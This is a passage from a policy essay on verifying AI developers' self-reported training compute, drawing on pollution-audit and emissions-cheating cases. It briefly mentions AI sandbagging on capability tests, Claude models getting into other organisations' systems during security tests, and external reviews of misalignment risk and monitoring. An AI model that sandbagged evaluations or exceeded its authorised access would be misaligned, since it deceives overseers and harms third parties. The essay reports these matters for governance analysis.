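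The essay acknowledges that dangerous models could arrive before the tool does, leaving the public unprotected in the meantime. The accuracy requirement makes this more likely, because officials would have to test the tool on about 300 dangerous models without a single miss to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of them. If only a handful existed, the Secretary could not properly make the finding and the law might never take effect. A final date by which the rule starts anyway would prevent this, though some companies might then face the high costs that the trigger was meant to avoid.

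The EU recently considered a conditional rule and rejected it. Technical standards for high-risk AI systems were late, which made the law harder to comply with. The European Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments therefore linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law has fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Companies can plan around a date more easily than around an official finding that the standards are ready. But if the standards are late again, the legislature will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies can't easily follow and amending the law again.

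Any conditional law needs someone to declare that the condition has been met. In the export bill, that would be the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who could delay the law by not making the finding. A legislature can reduce this risk by choosing a condition that an independent body already measures, such as the unemployment rate. This is much harder when the condition is a model's ability to help make a weapon.

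### Innovation that regulators cannot observe

Triggers respond only to what regulators measure. Regulators can count the hours a company spends on compliance, but not the companies never founded or the products never attempted because of the law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that these opportunity costs may far exceed compliance costs over time, because lost growth compounds. It cites a working paper that found the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, caused about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave. Researchers could count those apps because they already existed, but it is much harder to estimate how many others would have appeared without the law.

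Schrepel's study suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, asking entrepreneurs and investors about projects they abandoned, and running regulatory sandboxes, in which selected companies operate under lighter rules for a limited time. Each method has weaknesses. For example, countries differ in much more than their AI laws, and an investor may blame regulation for a project that would have failed anyway. Comparison is even harder for the American states' laws because they apply to every major developer in the world.

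The proposed trigger based on a fall in innovation would have the same problems. The number of new AI companies might drop because of higher interest rates or expensive chips, and reviewers would have to work out whether the law had contributed. Such a trigger is still useful for opening an investigation, but it would be a poor basis for automatically relaxing a safety rule.

The benefits of a law against catastrophe are hard to observe because the disasters it prevents don't happen, while compliance costs are visible from the first year. A regulator that relied on triggers from cost data alone would therefore be prompted to review rules for being too strict far more often than for being too weak. Sandboxes can't correct this bias for the most dangerous models, since few governments would exempt a frontier developer from its safety duties to observe the effects.

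## What goes wrong when companies report their own figures

Regulators have almost no independent way to check how much compute a company used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked American Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that all three rely on figures that companies supply themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate, that a company has disclosed every relevant training run, or that it hasn't found a way around a threshold.

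Of the three, only the EU's Act now attaches legal duties to a compute figure. Ansari credits the American order with showing that governments can run such a reporting system, but nobody tested its accuracy against a company trying to deceive. In October, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reported that tamper-resistant readings from chips still did not exist.

Officials in California, which Ansari's review does not cover, have even less information. SB 53 does not require developers to state training compute in their public transparency reports. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to send risk summaries to the state, but these need not include training compute either, so officials have no figure to check.

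### How reports fail

| Failure | Example | Likely sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A developer misjudges how busy its chips will be | Later corrections go up about as often as down |
| Favourable choice of method | A developer leaves out synthetic data because the rule doesn't mention it | The total drops when the method changes, or is always lower than an estimate made by a common method |
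| Selective or late disclosure | A developer gives a total for last year's model but not for its newest | Gaps in the series; filings that arrive after the model's release |
| False statement | A developer knowingly files a lower total than its logs show | Conflicts with cloud bills or statements to investors; totals bunched just under a threshold |
| Silence | A developer believes it is below the threshold and files nothing | No figure at all, despite large chip purchases or high test scores |

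Honest errors can bias the reported figures even if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. Suppose two European developers each train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's notification threshold of 10^25. One overestimates its total by 10% and notifies the Commission. The other underestimates by 15%, gets about 9.4 × 10^24, and does not notify. Both estimates are within the EU's 30% margin of error. The Commission receives only the overestimate, so reported figures just above the threshold will tend to be too high.

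Choices that favour the company all lower the reported total, and their effects compound. Three defensible decisions that each reduce the total by a tenth would turn 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP into about 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. A regulator that sees only the final figure can't tell whether the company made such choices or trained a smaller model.

Disclosure can be incomplete without breaking any rule, as when Amazon told the public only that its store had more than 45 million European users. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless they specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing. A developer could therefore use a model internally for some time before mentioning it in a summary.

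Bunching just below a threshold is the best-known statistical sign of false figures, but with so few models it is weak evidence. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and ten models have reported totals between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If such totals were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about five would fall on each side of the threshold, and the chance of nine or more falling below it would be about 1%. With only four models, all four would fall below it by chance one time in sixteen. Bunching can also occur when reports are accurate, because a developer may have deliberately trained a slightly smaller model. A regulator needs independent measurements to distinguish this from false reporting. If those measurements also bunch, developers are designing around the threshold; otherwise, the reports are wrong.

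A company's failure to report is the hardest problem to detect because it leaves no figure to analyse. It may also be innocent, since a company that assumes it is far below the threshold has little reason to calculate its total compute. A legislature could require every developer above a lower level, such as 10^25 FLOP, to file an estimate even if it has no other duties. A company that wrongly assumed it was below the main threshold would then at least have filed a figure.

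### When understating pays

A company that cares only about money gains by understating its compute when

G > p × (F + L)

G is what the company saves by staying outside the law's scope, p is the chance that someone detects the understatement, F is the legal penalty, and L is all the company's other losses, such as lost customers.

In California, the fine F is small. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it in court. Suppose that complying with SB 53 would cost a developer $3 million a year, though the real cost could be much lower or higher.

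| Chance of detection | Total loss needed to cancel out a $3 million saving | Loss needed on top of one maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $6 million | $5 million |
| 20% | $15 million | $14 million |
| 5% | $60 million | $59 million |

On these numbers, a single maximum penalty would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. But if a court counted a missing framework, a missing transparency report and four missing quarterly summaries as separate violations, the maximum total penalty would be $6 million, which would deter the developer if the chance of detection exceeded 50%.

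The saving from hiding a model also depends on the company's existing obligations. A large developer with one covered model already has to publish a framework and send summaries, so hiding a second model might save it only the cost of another transparency report. If that report cost $200,000, a single maximum penalty would be enough to outweigh the saving at any chance of detection above 20%. The incentive to hide a model is much stronger for a company that has only one model that might be covered, if that model is close to the threshold.

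The penalty section has two other weaknesses. It applies only to large frontier developers, so F under this section is zero for smaller ones, even though they must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It also doesn't list a wrong compute total as a violation. A large developer that wrongly treated itself as outside the law's scope would be liable for failing to publish the required documents. The separate ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the company's own framework, and it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

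Damage to a company's reputation could easily cost it more than the fine. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose $14 million, the amount in the table's third row, if being caught misreporting reduced one year's sales by 2.8%. But customers may not care about a dispute over whether synthetic data counts as training, so the risk to reputation deters outright lies more than it deters choosing a favourable method.

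Whistleblowers make detection of false figures more likely. If 20 employees know the true total and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 33% chance that at least one will. With only five such employees, the chance is under 10%. Assuming independence probably overstates these chances, because colleagues who work for the same company and own its shares have similar reasons to keep quiet.

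SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law. These employees can sue their employer and ask a court for an injunction, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. However, the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the logs of a training run may well know its total compute better than anyone on the safety team and still have no protection under this law. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed each year, starting in January 2027. A low number of reports could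 mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to speak.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

AI reporting is too new for anyone to know how often companies misstate their compute. Environmental regulators have much longer experience, and in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists compared reported pollution with independent measurements. Factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits, but each chose and paid its own auditor. Factories in the control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the estimated cost of taking the required readings, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them all.

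*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending partly on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

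The old system had produced very misleading figures. In its audits, only 7% of readings for particulates, a kind of air pollution, were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers' readings. The audit readings also showed the bunching described above, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The factories had not kept their pollution just under the limit, so the auditors must have invented many of the figures.

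Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell from about 29% to about 5% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution when the central fund paid them, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, since the auditors' particulate readings still bunched below the limit more often than the engineers' measurements did.

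Average pollution at the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. A few control factories with extremely high readings account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme values. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator punished the worst offenders most severely, so factories far above the limit had the most to gain from cleaning up.

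Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but this evidence isn't experimental. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI. The Gujarat auditors were qualified outsiders who could lose their licences for cheating, and they still produced figures that suited the companies paying them. An AI developer reporting its own compute has at least as much interest in the result. Enforcement is less comparable, because Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial, a far more serious threat to a business than a $1 million fine. More accurate reports might change AI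 developers' behaviour much less if little happened to those whose figures were bad.

An engineer can check a chimney's reported emissions by taking another reading ten days later, but nobody will repeat a frontier training run to check how much compute it used, so an inspector has to rely on records made at the time. However, there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could examine all of them instead of a random fifth.

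### Volkswagen and the official emissions test

Car makers in the United States certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emission standards (EPA, 2015). In 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating. The company had installed software that recognised an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The Congressional Research Service cites a reported 11 million worldwide.

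EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion over the cars with smaller engines, followed by $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The prospect of such losses hadn't prevented years of cheating. Even a huge penalty does little to deter people who don't expect to be caught. If managers had foreseen a loss of $19 billion but put the chance of discovery at 1%, the expected cost would have been $190 million, or about $320 per American car, and cheating would have paid if it saved more than that. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody outside the company knows what odds its managers had in mind.

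The closest parallel in AI is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test. Training compute is less exposed to this problem because it accumulates over months instead of being measured in one recognisable session. With compute, the risk is that the company keeps inaccurate records or adds them up in a misleading way.

### Official and measured emissions in Europe

Reported figures can also become less accurate without anyone breaking the law. Europe regulates cars' carbon dioxide emissions using a standard laboratory test. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, compared the official results with fuel use on the road. Under the old test, cars first registered in 2001 emitted 4% more than their official figures, while those registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more. The gap became much smaller after the EU began to introduce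 a more realistic test in 2017, but then started to grow again.

New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, which gave the researchers data from about eight million vehicles. They estimate that average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the real one by 1%. A regulator who looked only at the official figures would have concluded that petrol and diesel cars were improving steadily, when they had hardly improved.

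Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, show how a favourable assumption can make official figures misleading. The official test overestimates how often people drive them on electricity. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of EU data by the campaign group T&E, reports that their average official emissions fell from 28 grams per kilometre for cars registered in 2023 to 24 for those registered in 2024, while their on-road emissions rose from 138 to 145. T&E wants stricter rules, but the on-road figures come from meters in the cars.

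The official figure for a car depends on a detailed public procedure, whereas American developers have no prescribed method for calculating training compute, so they have more room than carmakers to make choices that favour them. A rule for counting compute that leaves out distillation or synthetic data also resembles the assumption about electric driving, because its error grows as developers do more of the uncounted work.

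### How bias defeats a deviation test

How much biased reports distort a deviation test depends on whether the bias changes over time. Suppose lawmakers expect the compute used for a typical leading model to double each year, but it actually triples. Their test fails when the figure is more than twice the baseline. The table gives totals in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Year | Baseline | True total | Companies always report 70% | The share reported falls by a third each year |
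|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 21 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 90 | 63 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 270 | 189 | 80 |

With accurate figures, the test fails in year 2, when the true total is 2.25 times the baseline. If companies always report 70% of the true total, the reported total still triples each year but doesn't reach twice the baseline until year 3. The regulator can avoid this delay by starting the baseline from the first reported figure, 7, instead of the true one. The baseline in year 2 would then be 28, and the reported total of 63 would again be 2.25 times as high.

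A growing bias is much worse. In the last column, the reported total doubles each year, exactly as lawmakers expected, so the reported figures always pass the test. By year 3, the typical model uses 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the American threshold, but its reported total is 8 × 10^25.

Two sources of European car data give different figures for the gap between real and official emissions, but both show it growing. For cars other than plug-in hybrids, the fuel meters showed that real emissions exceeded official ones by 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Fuel use that drivers recorded on a German website showed a gap of only 11 to 12%. A regulator could have seen from either source that the official test was becoming less realistic.

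Small biases matter less in AI than in car emissions because the indicators move much faster. The gap under the old European test grew by about 2% a year, which was serious because the official figures were changing by only a few per cent a year. The same bias would barely affect a test of something that triples annually. In the table, companies had to cut the reported share by a third every year to hide that trend. Deliberate understatement on that scale would be hard to sustain, but a shift towards work that the rules don't count could have the same effect without dishonesty.

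Understated compute also makes the number of models above a threshold look too low. It makes algorithmic efficiency look too high, because developers seem to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency really triples each year while the reported share of compute falls by a third each year, measured efficiency will rise 4.5-fold a year. A regulator that sees efficiency accelerate while the number of covered models stays flat should therefore consider whether methods have improved or the reports have become less complete.

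For car emissions, the EU deals with this problem by requiring the Commission to compare the official figures with meter readings and track the gap over time. The European Environment Agency says the latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans. The Commission must also assess a mechanism that would adjust manufacturers' results if the gap grows. Knowing the size of the gap doesn't settle what to do about it. T&E reports that car makers are lobbying to cancel an update planned for 2027 that would bring the official figures for plug-in hybrids closer to reality.

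### Why regulators still need companies' figures

Companies have far better data on training compute than anyone else, because they can calculate it from their own logs. Reporting the total also takes little extra effort once the rules define what to count, because companies need the same records to plan their work and pay for their chips. Even a regulator that could inspect every data centre would probably start from the company's account and look for discrepancies.

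A report also creates a legal record. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies that courts may compare what they tell regulators with what they tell investors and customers. New York's RAISE Act explicitly prohibits materially false or misleading reports to the regulator. Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2025, up from about seven in 2023.

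Pao and colleagues' main example is Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it was legally required to give regulators a full account. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed, partly because the company's public statements differed from the regulatory record. That ruling came more than a year after the crash and didn't decide whether Cruise was liable, so this kind of liability is too slow to correct a figure that a regulator needs every quarter.

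The same ruling shows why a law should require a number and define it. Cruise had described its cars as both "fully driverless" and having "Level 4" autonomy. The court let investors challenge only the second phrase, because an engineering standard gives it a precise meaning. Similarly, it would be much easier to disprove a filing that a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP under a stated counting rule than a claim that the model is "below frontier scale." California loses this advantage by not requiring the figure. Liability may also make companies' other public statements less informative. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition.

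Reporting compute figures can expose trade secrets. Rivals can tell from a compute total how much a company is prepared to spend on a model, and they can work out other details by combining the total with what they already know. If a competitor learns that a model has 400 billion parameters and took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it can use the standard formula to estimate that the training data came to about 40 trillion tokens. Separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data would be more useful to a regulator but would also reveal more about the company's methods.

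SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise for a safety framework, but a compute total is a single number, so redacting it removes all the information. Confidential filing would work better for compute totals. The state could then publish industry totals immediately and each company's figures after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors but would still let outside researchers check for bunching and unexplained changes of method.

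## Checking the figures companies report

A company that reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model may have added up its records wrongly, or it may have done some of the work on chips that don't appear in them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives auditors a task for each problem. They confirm that the company used the chips they can see as it claims, and they rule out work on any others. The methods below are ordered from the cheapest and least intrusive to the most expensive and intrusive.

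| Method | What it can establish | Main source of error | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting format | Whether a company's figures agree with each other and can be compared with other companies' | A false report can still be consistent | Needs only rules and a database |
| Public facts about chips, power and spending | Whether a company could have trained a model of a given size | Chips do many jobs, and outsiders don't know how busy they are | Usable now for large sites |
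| Cloud providers' records | How many chip-hours a customer used, and probably whether for training | Each provider sees only its own chips | The records already exist |
| Auditors with access to logs | Which jobs went into a model, and how a company divided its compute | Missing or misclassified jobs | Pilot assessments; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Measurement built into chips | How many operations the chips performed, whatever the company says | Tampering, and older chips without meters | Years of development away |

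### A common format and a register of models

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for designing accounting rules that leave little room for gaming, give consistent results across companies and countries, and don't discourage companies from reducing risks. For example, if safety tests counted toward training compute, a developer just under a threshold could stay there by testing less.

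A format should also specify how precise the figures must be. Under the EU's 30% margin, a regulator can be sure that a model is below 10^26 FLOP only if the reported total is under about 7.7 × 10^25. With a 10% margin, the reported total would only have to be under about 9.1 × 10^25, which would leave far fewer models needing a closer look. Developers could meet the tighter standard more easily after training than before it.

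*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential national database for such figures. Developers would register each model before deployment, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Each entry would include the number of parameters, the amount and type of training data, the hardware, and the compute used in training, retraining and post-training.

Officials could check the figures a developer reports against each other. If a developer registers a model with 400 billion active parameters, 40 trillion training tokens and a total of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, at least one figure is wrong, because the standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training alone. A developer could pass this check by falsifying every figure consistently, but its own records could then disprove several of its statements.

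McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of annual revenue and requiring businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered. A 1% fine on a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $100 million, 100 times California's maximum for one violation. But if registration is required only before deployment, a company might never register a model that it uses only internally.

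### Public facts about chips, power and spending

Outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. It divides that revenue among the customers using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit each company's reported spending on equipment.

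These estimates can rule out a large training run by a small company more easily than they can show that a large company carried one out. With 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, even at full speed. With 50,000 chips it could do so in 23 days, so knowing that a company owns that many tells us almost nothing about how much compute it used for any one model. Spending estimates have a similar limit. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a company with $10 million couldn't have bought enough compute, but a company with $10 billion could have bought it many times over.

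The records also leave many chips unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15%, though it searched only large sites. Owners may also rent their chips to someone else.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about 29 days to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 289 days to pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same site could train a model that matches today's 10^26 FLOP model in about 96 days next year, and in about 32 days the year after.

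### A cross-check from electricity use

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold. It says that all the training took place at one data centre, whose meter shows an average of 60 megawatts over the 90 days of the run. An upper bound on the training compute is

C ≤ P × t × e

where P is the power in watts, t is the time in seconds, and e is the most operations the chips can perform with one joule of energy (one watt for one second).

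If the site uses H100s, which have a rated power of 700 watts and a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, then e is about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The site used 4.7 × 10^14 joules, so the upper bound is about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that all the energy went to the chips and that they never waited for data.

More realistic assumptions lower the estimate. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. Typical utilisation in large training runs is 30 to 50%.

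| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All power goes to the chips, at full speed (upper bound) | 6.7 × 10^26 |
| Half the power goes to the chips, at full speed | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Half the power goes to the chips, at 50% utilisation | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Half the power goes to the chips, at 30% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| The developer's report | 8 × 10^25 |

The reported figure is consistent with the upper bound, since the true figure could lie anywhere below that bound. But the reported figure implies a utilisation of only 24%, which is low enough to justify asking the developer why. There may be a good explanation, such as chips standing idle, serving customers or running experiments. If utilisation during training was 40%, the reported figure can be right only if the chips spent about 40% of their time not training this model. The developer's job records should show what they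 were doing instead.

The upper bound is most useful when it falls below a threshold. A site with H100s that drew less than 9 megawatts on average over 90 days couldn't have reached 10^26 FLOP in that time under any of these assumptions.

The result depends on the chips and the number format. Newer chips perform more operations per joule, and H100s can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A regulator that doesn't know the hardware or the number format has to assume the most efficient combination available. Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, which works out at 1,000 watts per H100 including overheads, would raise the three middle rows of the table by 40%. If the developer trained at several sites, the regulator would have to add the sites' figures together.

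Electricity use can't show what kind of work the chips did, either. Ansari notes that climate simulations and other scientific computing can produce meter readings much like those from AI training, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

### Records held by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers could use this information to estimate a customer's total compute and to tell whether a large job was training a model or running one. Providers would need to see the customer's code and data to tell what it trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

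Ansari rates billing records as ready to use because providers already collect chip-hours, chip types, network traffic and power draw for their own purposes. Software that classifies jobs from these signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, the software produces many false alarms when training is rare. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would find 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

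A customer could also spread its training across several providers. If it divided 10^26 FLOP equally among five, each would record only 2 × 10^25. Ansari describes a proposal that providers issue warnings when a customer's chip-hours reach set fractions of a legal threshold. With a warning at a tenth of the threshold, all five would issue one, and a regulator that received them all could add up the customer's compute. Providers would need to know who their customers are and who owns those customers, which Ansari considers feasible in the near term.

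Computing providers aren't always independent of the AI developers they supply. Google supplies the computing for its own models, and other leading developers have close partnerships with cloud companies. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal supply, so that a company couldn't avoid them by supplying its own computing. But then the record meant to provide an outside check comes from the company being checked, and someone else has to verify it.

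An American rule of 16 November 2026 will produce some customer records, though for a different purpose. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters need a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Officials will treat a data centre as potentially in violation if it doesn't answer questions about its customers. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States, where an American regulator would most need records to check domestic developers.

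### Dean and Larsen's compute log

A provider's bill shows how many chip-hours a customer used, but an auditor inside the customer's company can find out what they were used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, contains the most detailed scheme for auditing how companies use compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow the development of more capable AI by moving compute from research to other uses, and nobody would trust a company's claim to have done so without a way to check it.

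Each company would keep a database of all the computing it does, measured in chip-hours. Every entry would give the type of chip and the time of the job, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

- **Research and development:** the job's owner, its code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that started it, if there was one.
- **Serving customers:** the account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the results feed into training and, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it, a transcript.
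- **Internal use of models:** similar details, plus any research jobs that the model launched.
- **Monitoring:** the owner, the model, the number of tokens and the job it was watching.

The company would count its different chips in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems would then sort its computing jobs by whether they advance the company's AI capabilities. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that many cases are borderline. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new equipment not yet in use.

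It would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 66% of compute goes to capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training material. 19% serves customers without feeding into training, 4% runs safeguards against misuse, 4% goes to other research and 7% is idle. If the company slowed down, the capabilities share might fall to 20% and the customer share might rise to 51%.

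An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, which would explain the method and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The disclosure would also describe about 30 projects reported outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category actually belonged in it, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest and a reader can recognise a misclassified project.

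Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. The figure comes from their analysis of those measures, not from a trial, and it doesn't apply to the basic scheme. When they introduced the proposal on their blog, they said they had published it relatively quickly and weren't very confident in any particular detail.

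Figures with an error of 6% would be accurate enough to show that a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, but far too inaccurate to check a compute threshold. A company running 500,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 6.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. An error of 6% of that total would be about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the American threshold and enough to conceal an entire frontier training run.

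The log could still help to enforce a threshold. It records which model each customer-serving job used, but its research entries have no such field. A regulator would need companies to add one so that an auditor could find every job that went into a model and add up their compute. The auditor would also need to convert chip-hours into FLOP, using measured utilisation.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with heavier penalties. They expect this to prompt internal checks, because a chief executive would want to be sure the figures were true before signing them.

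Preparing records for an outsider can expose honest mistakes, as Anthropic found in 2026. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and had found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff who were assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, then came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

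### Who chooses the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of whether a company is following its own safety framework, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains. An auditor could therefore approve a company without recalculating any model's training compute, unless the framework promised an accurate count. A developer that wrongly believed it was below the threshold wouldn't be audited. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further by having the government license auditors and requiring them to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate.

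The Gujarat pollution trial showed how badly audits can go wrong when companies choose and pay their auditors. AI evaluators already feel some pressure to please the companies they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, November 2026).

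After debate over SB 813 and other proposals for independent verification, California now has laws to create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them, and Governor Newsom has brought forward their implementation. A registry lets the state identify qualified auditors, but they can still lose clients by being strict. In November, the governor's expert panel suggested licensing auditors, with the power to revoke a licence, and considering whether the state should assign them to companies. Assigning auditors is closer to what worked in Gujarat, where it was only part of the reform.

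A shortage of capable auditors may limit what the state can do. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes outside evaluators as short of resources and often unable to see much of how companies develop their models. If only three firms can do the work and two of them already advise the company being audited, only one is left, and the state cannot assign an auditor at random. A state could begin by paying a second team to repeat part of each audit, which gives even a company's own auditor a reason to be careful.

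### What an auditor sees and what the public sees

An assessment also depends on what the company shows the assessor. METR's access has grown. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents working inside those companies.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They had read an internal version of the risk report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the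 public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. The reviewers also relied entirely on the internal report, so they couldn't check it against the company's underlying records.

METR's next review, published in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more information, including extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted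 material.

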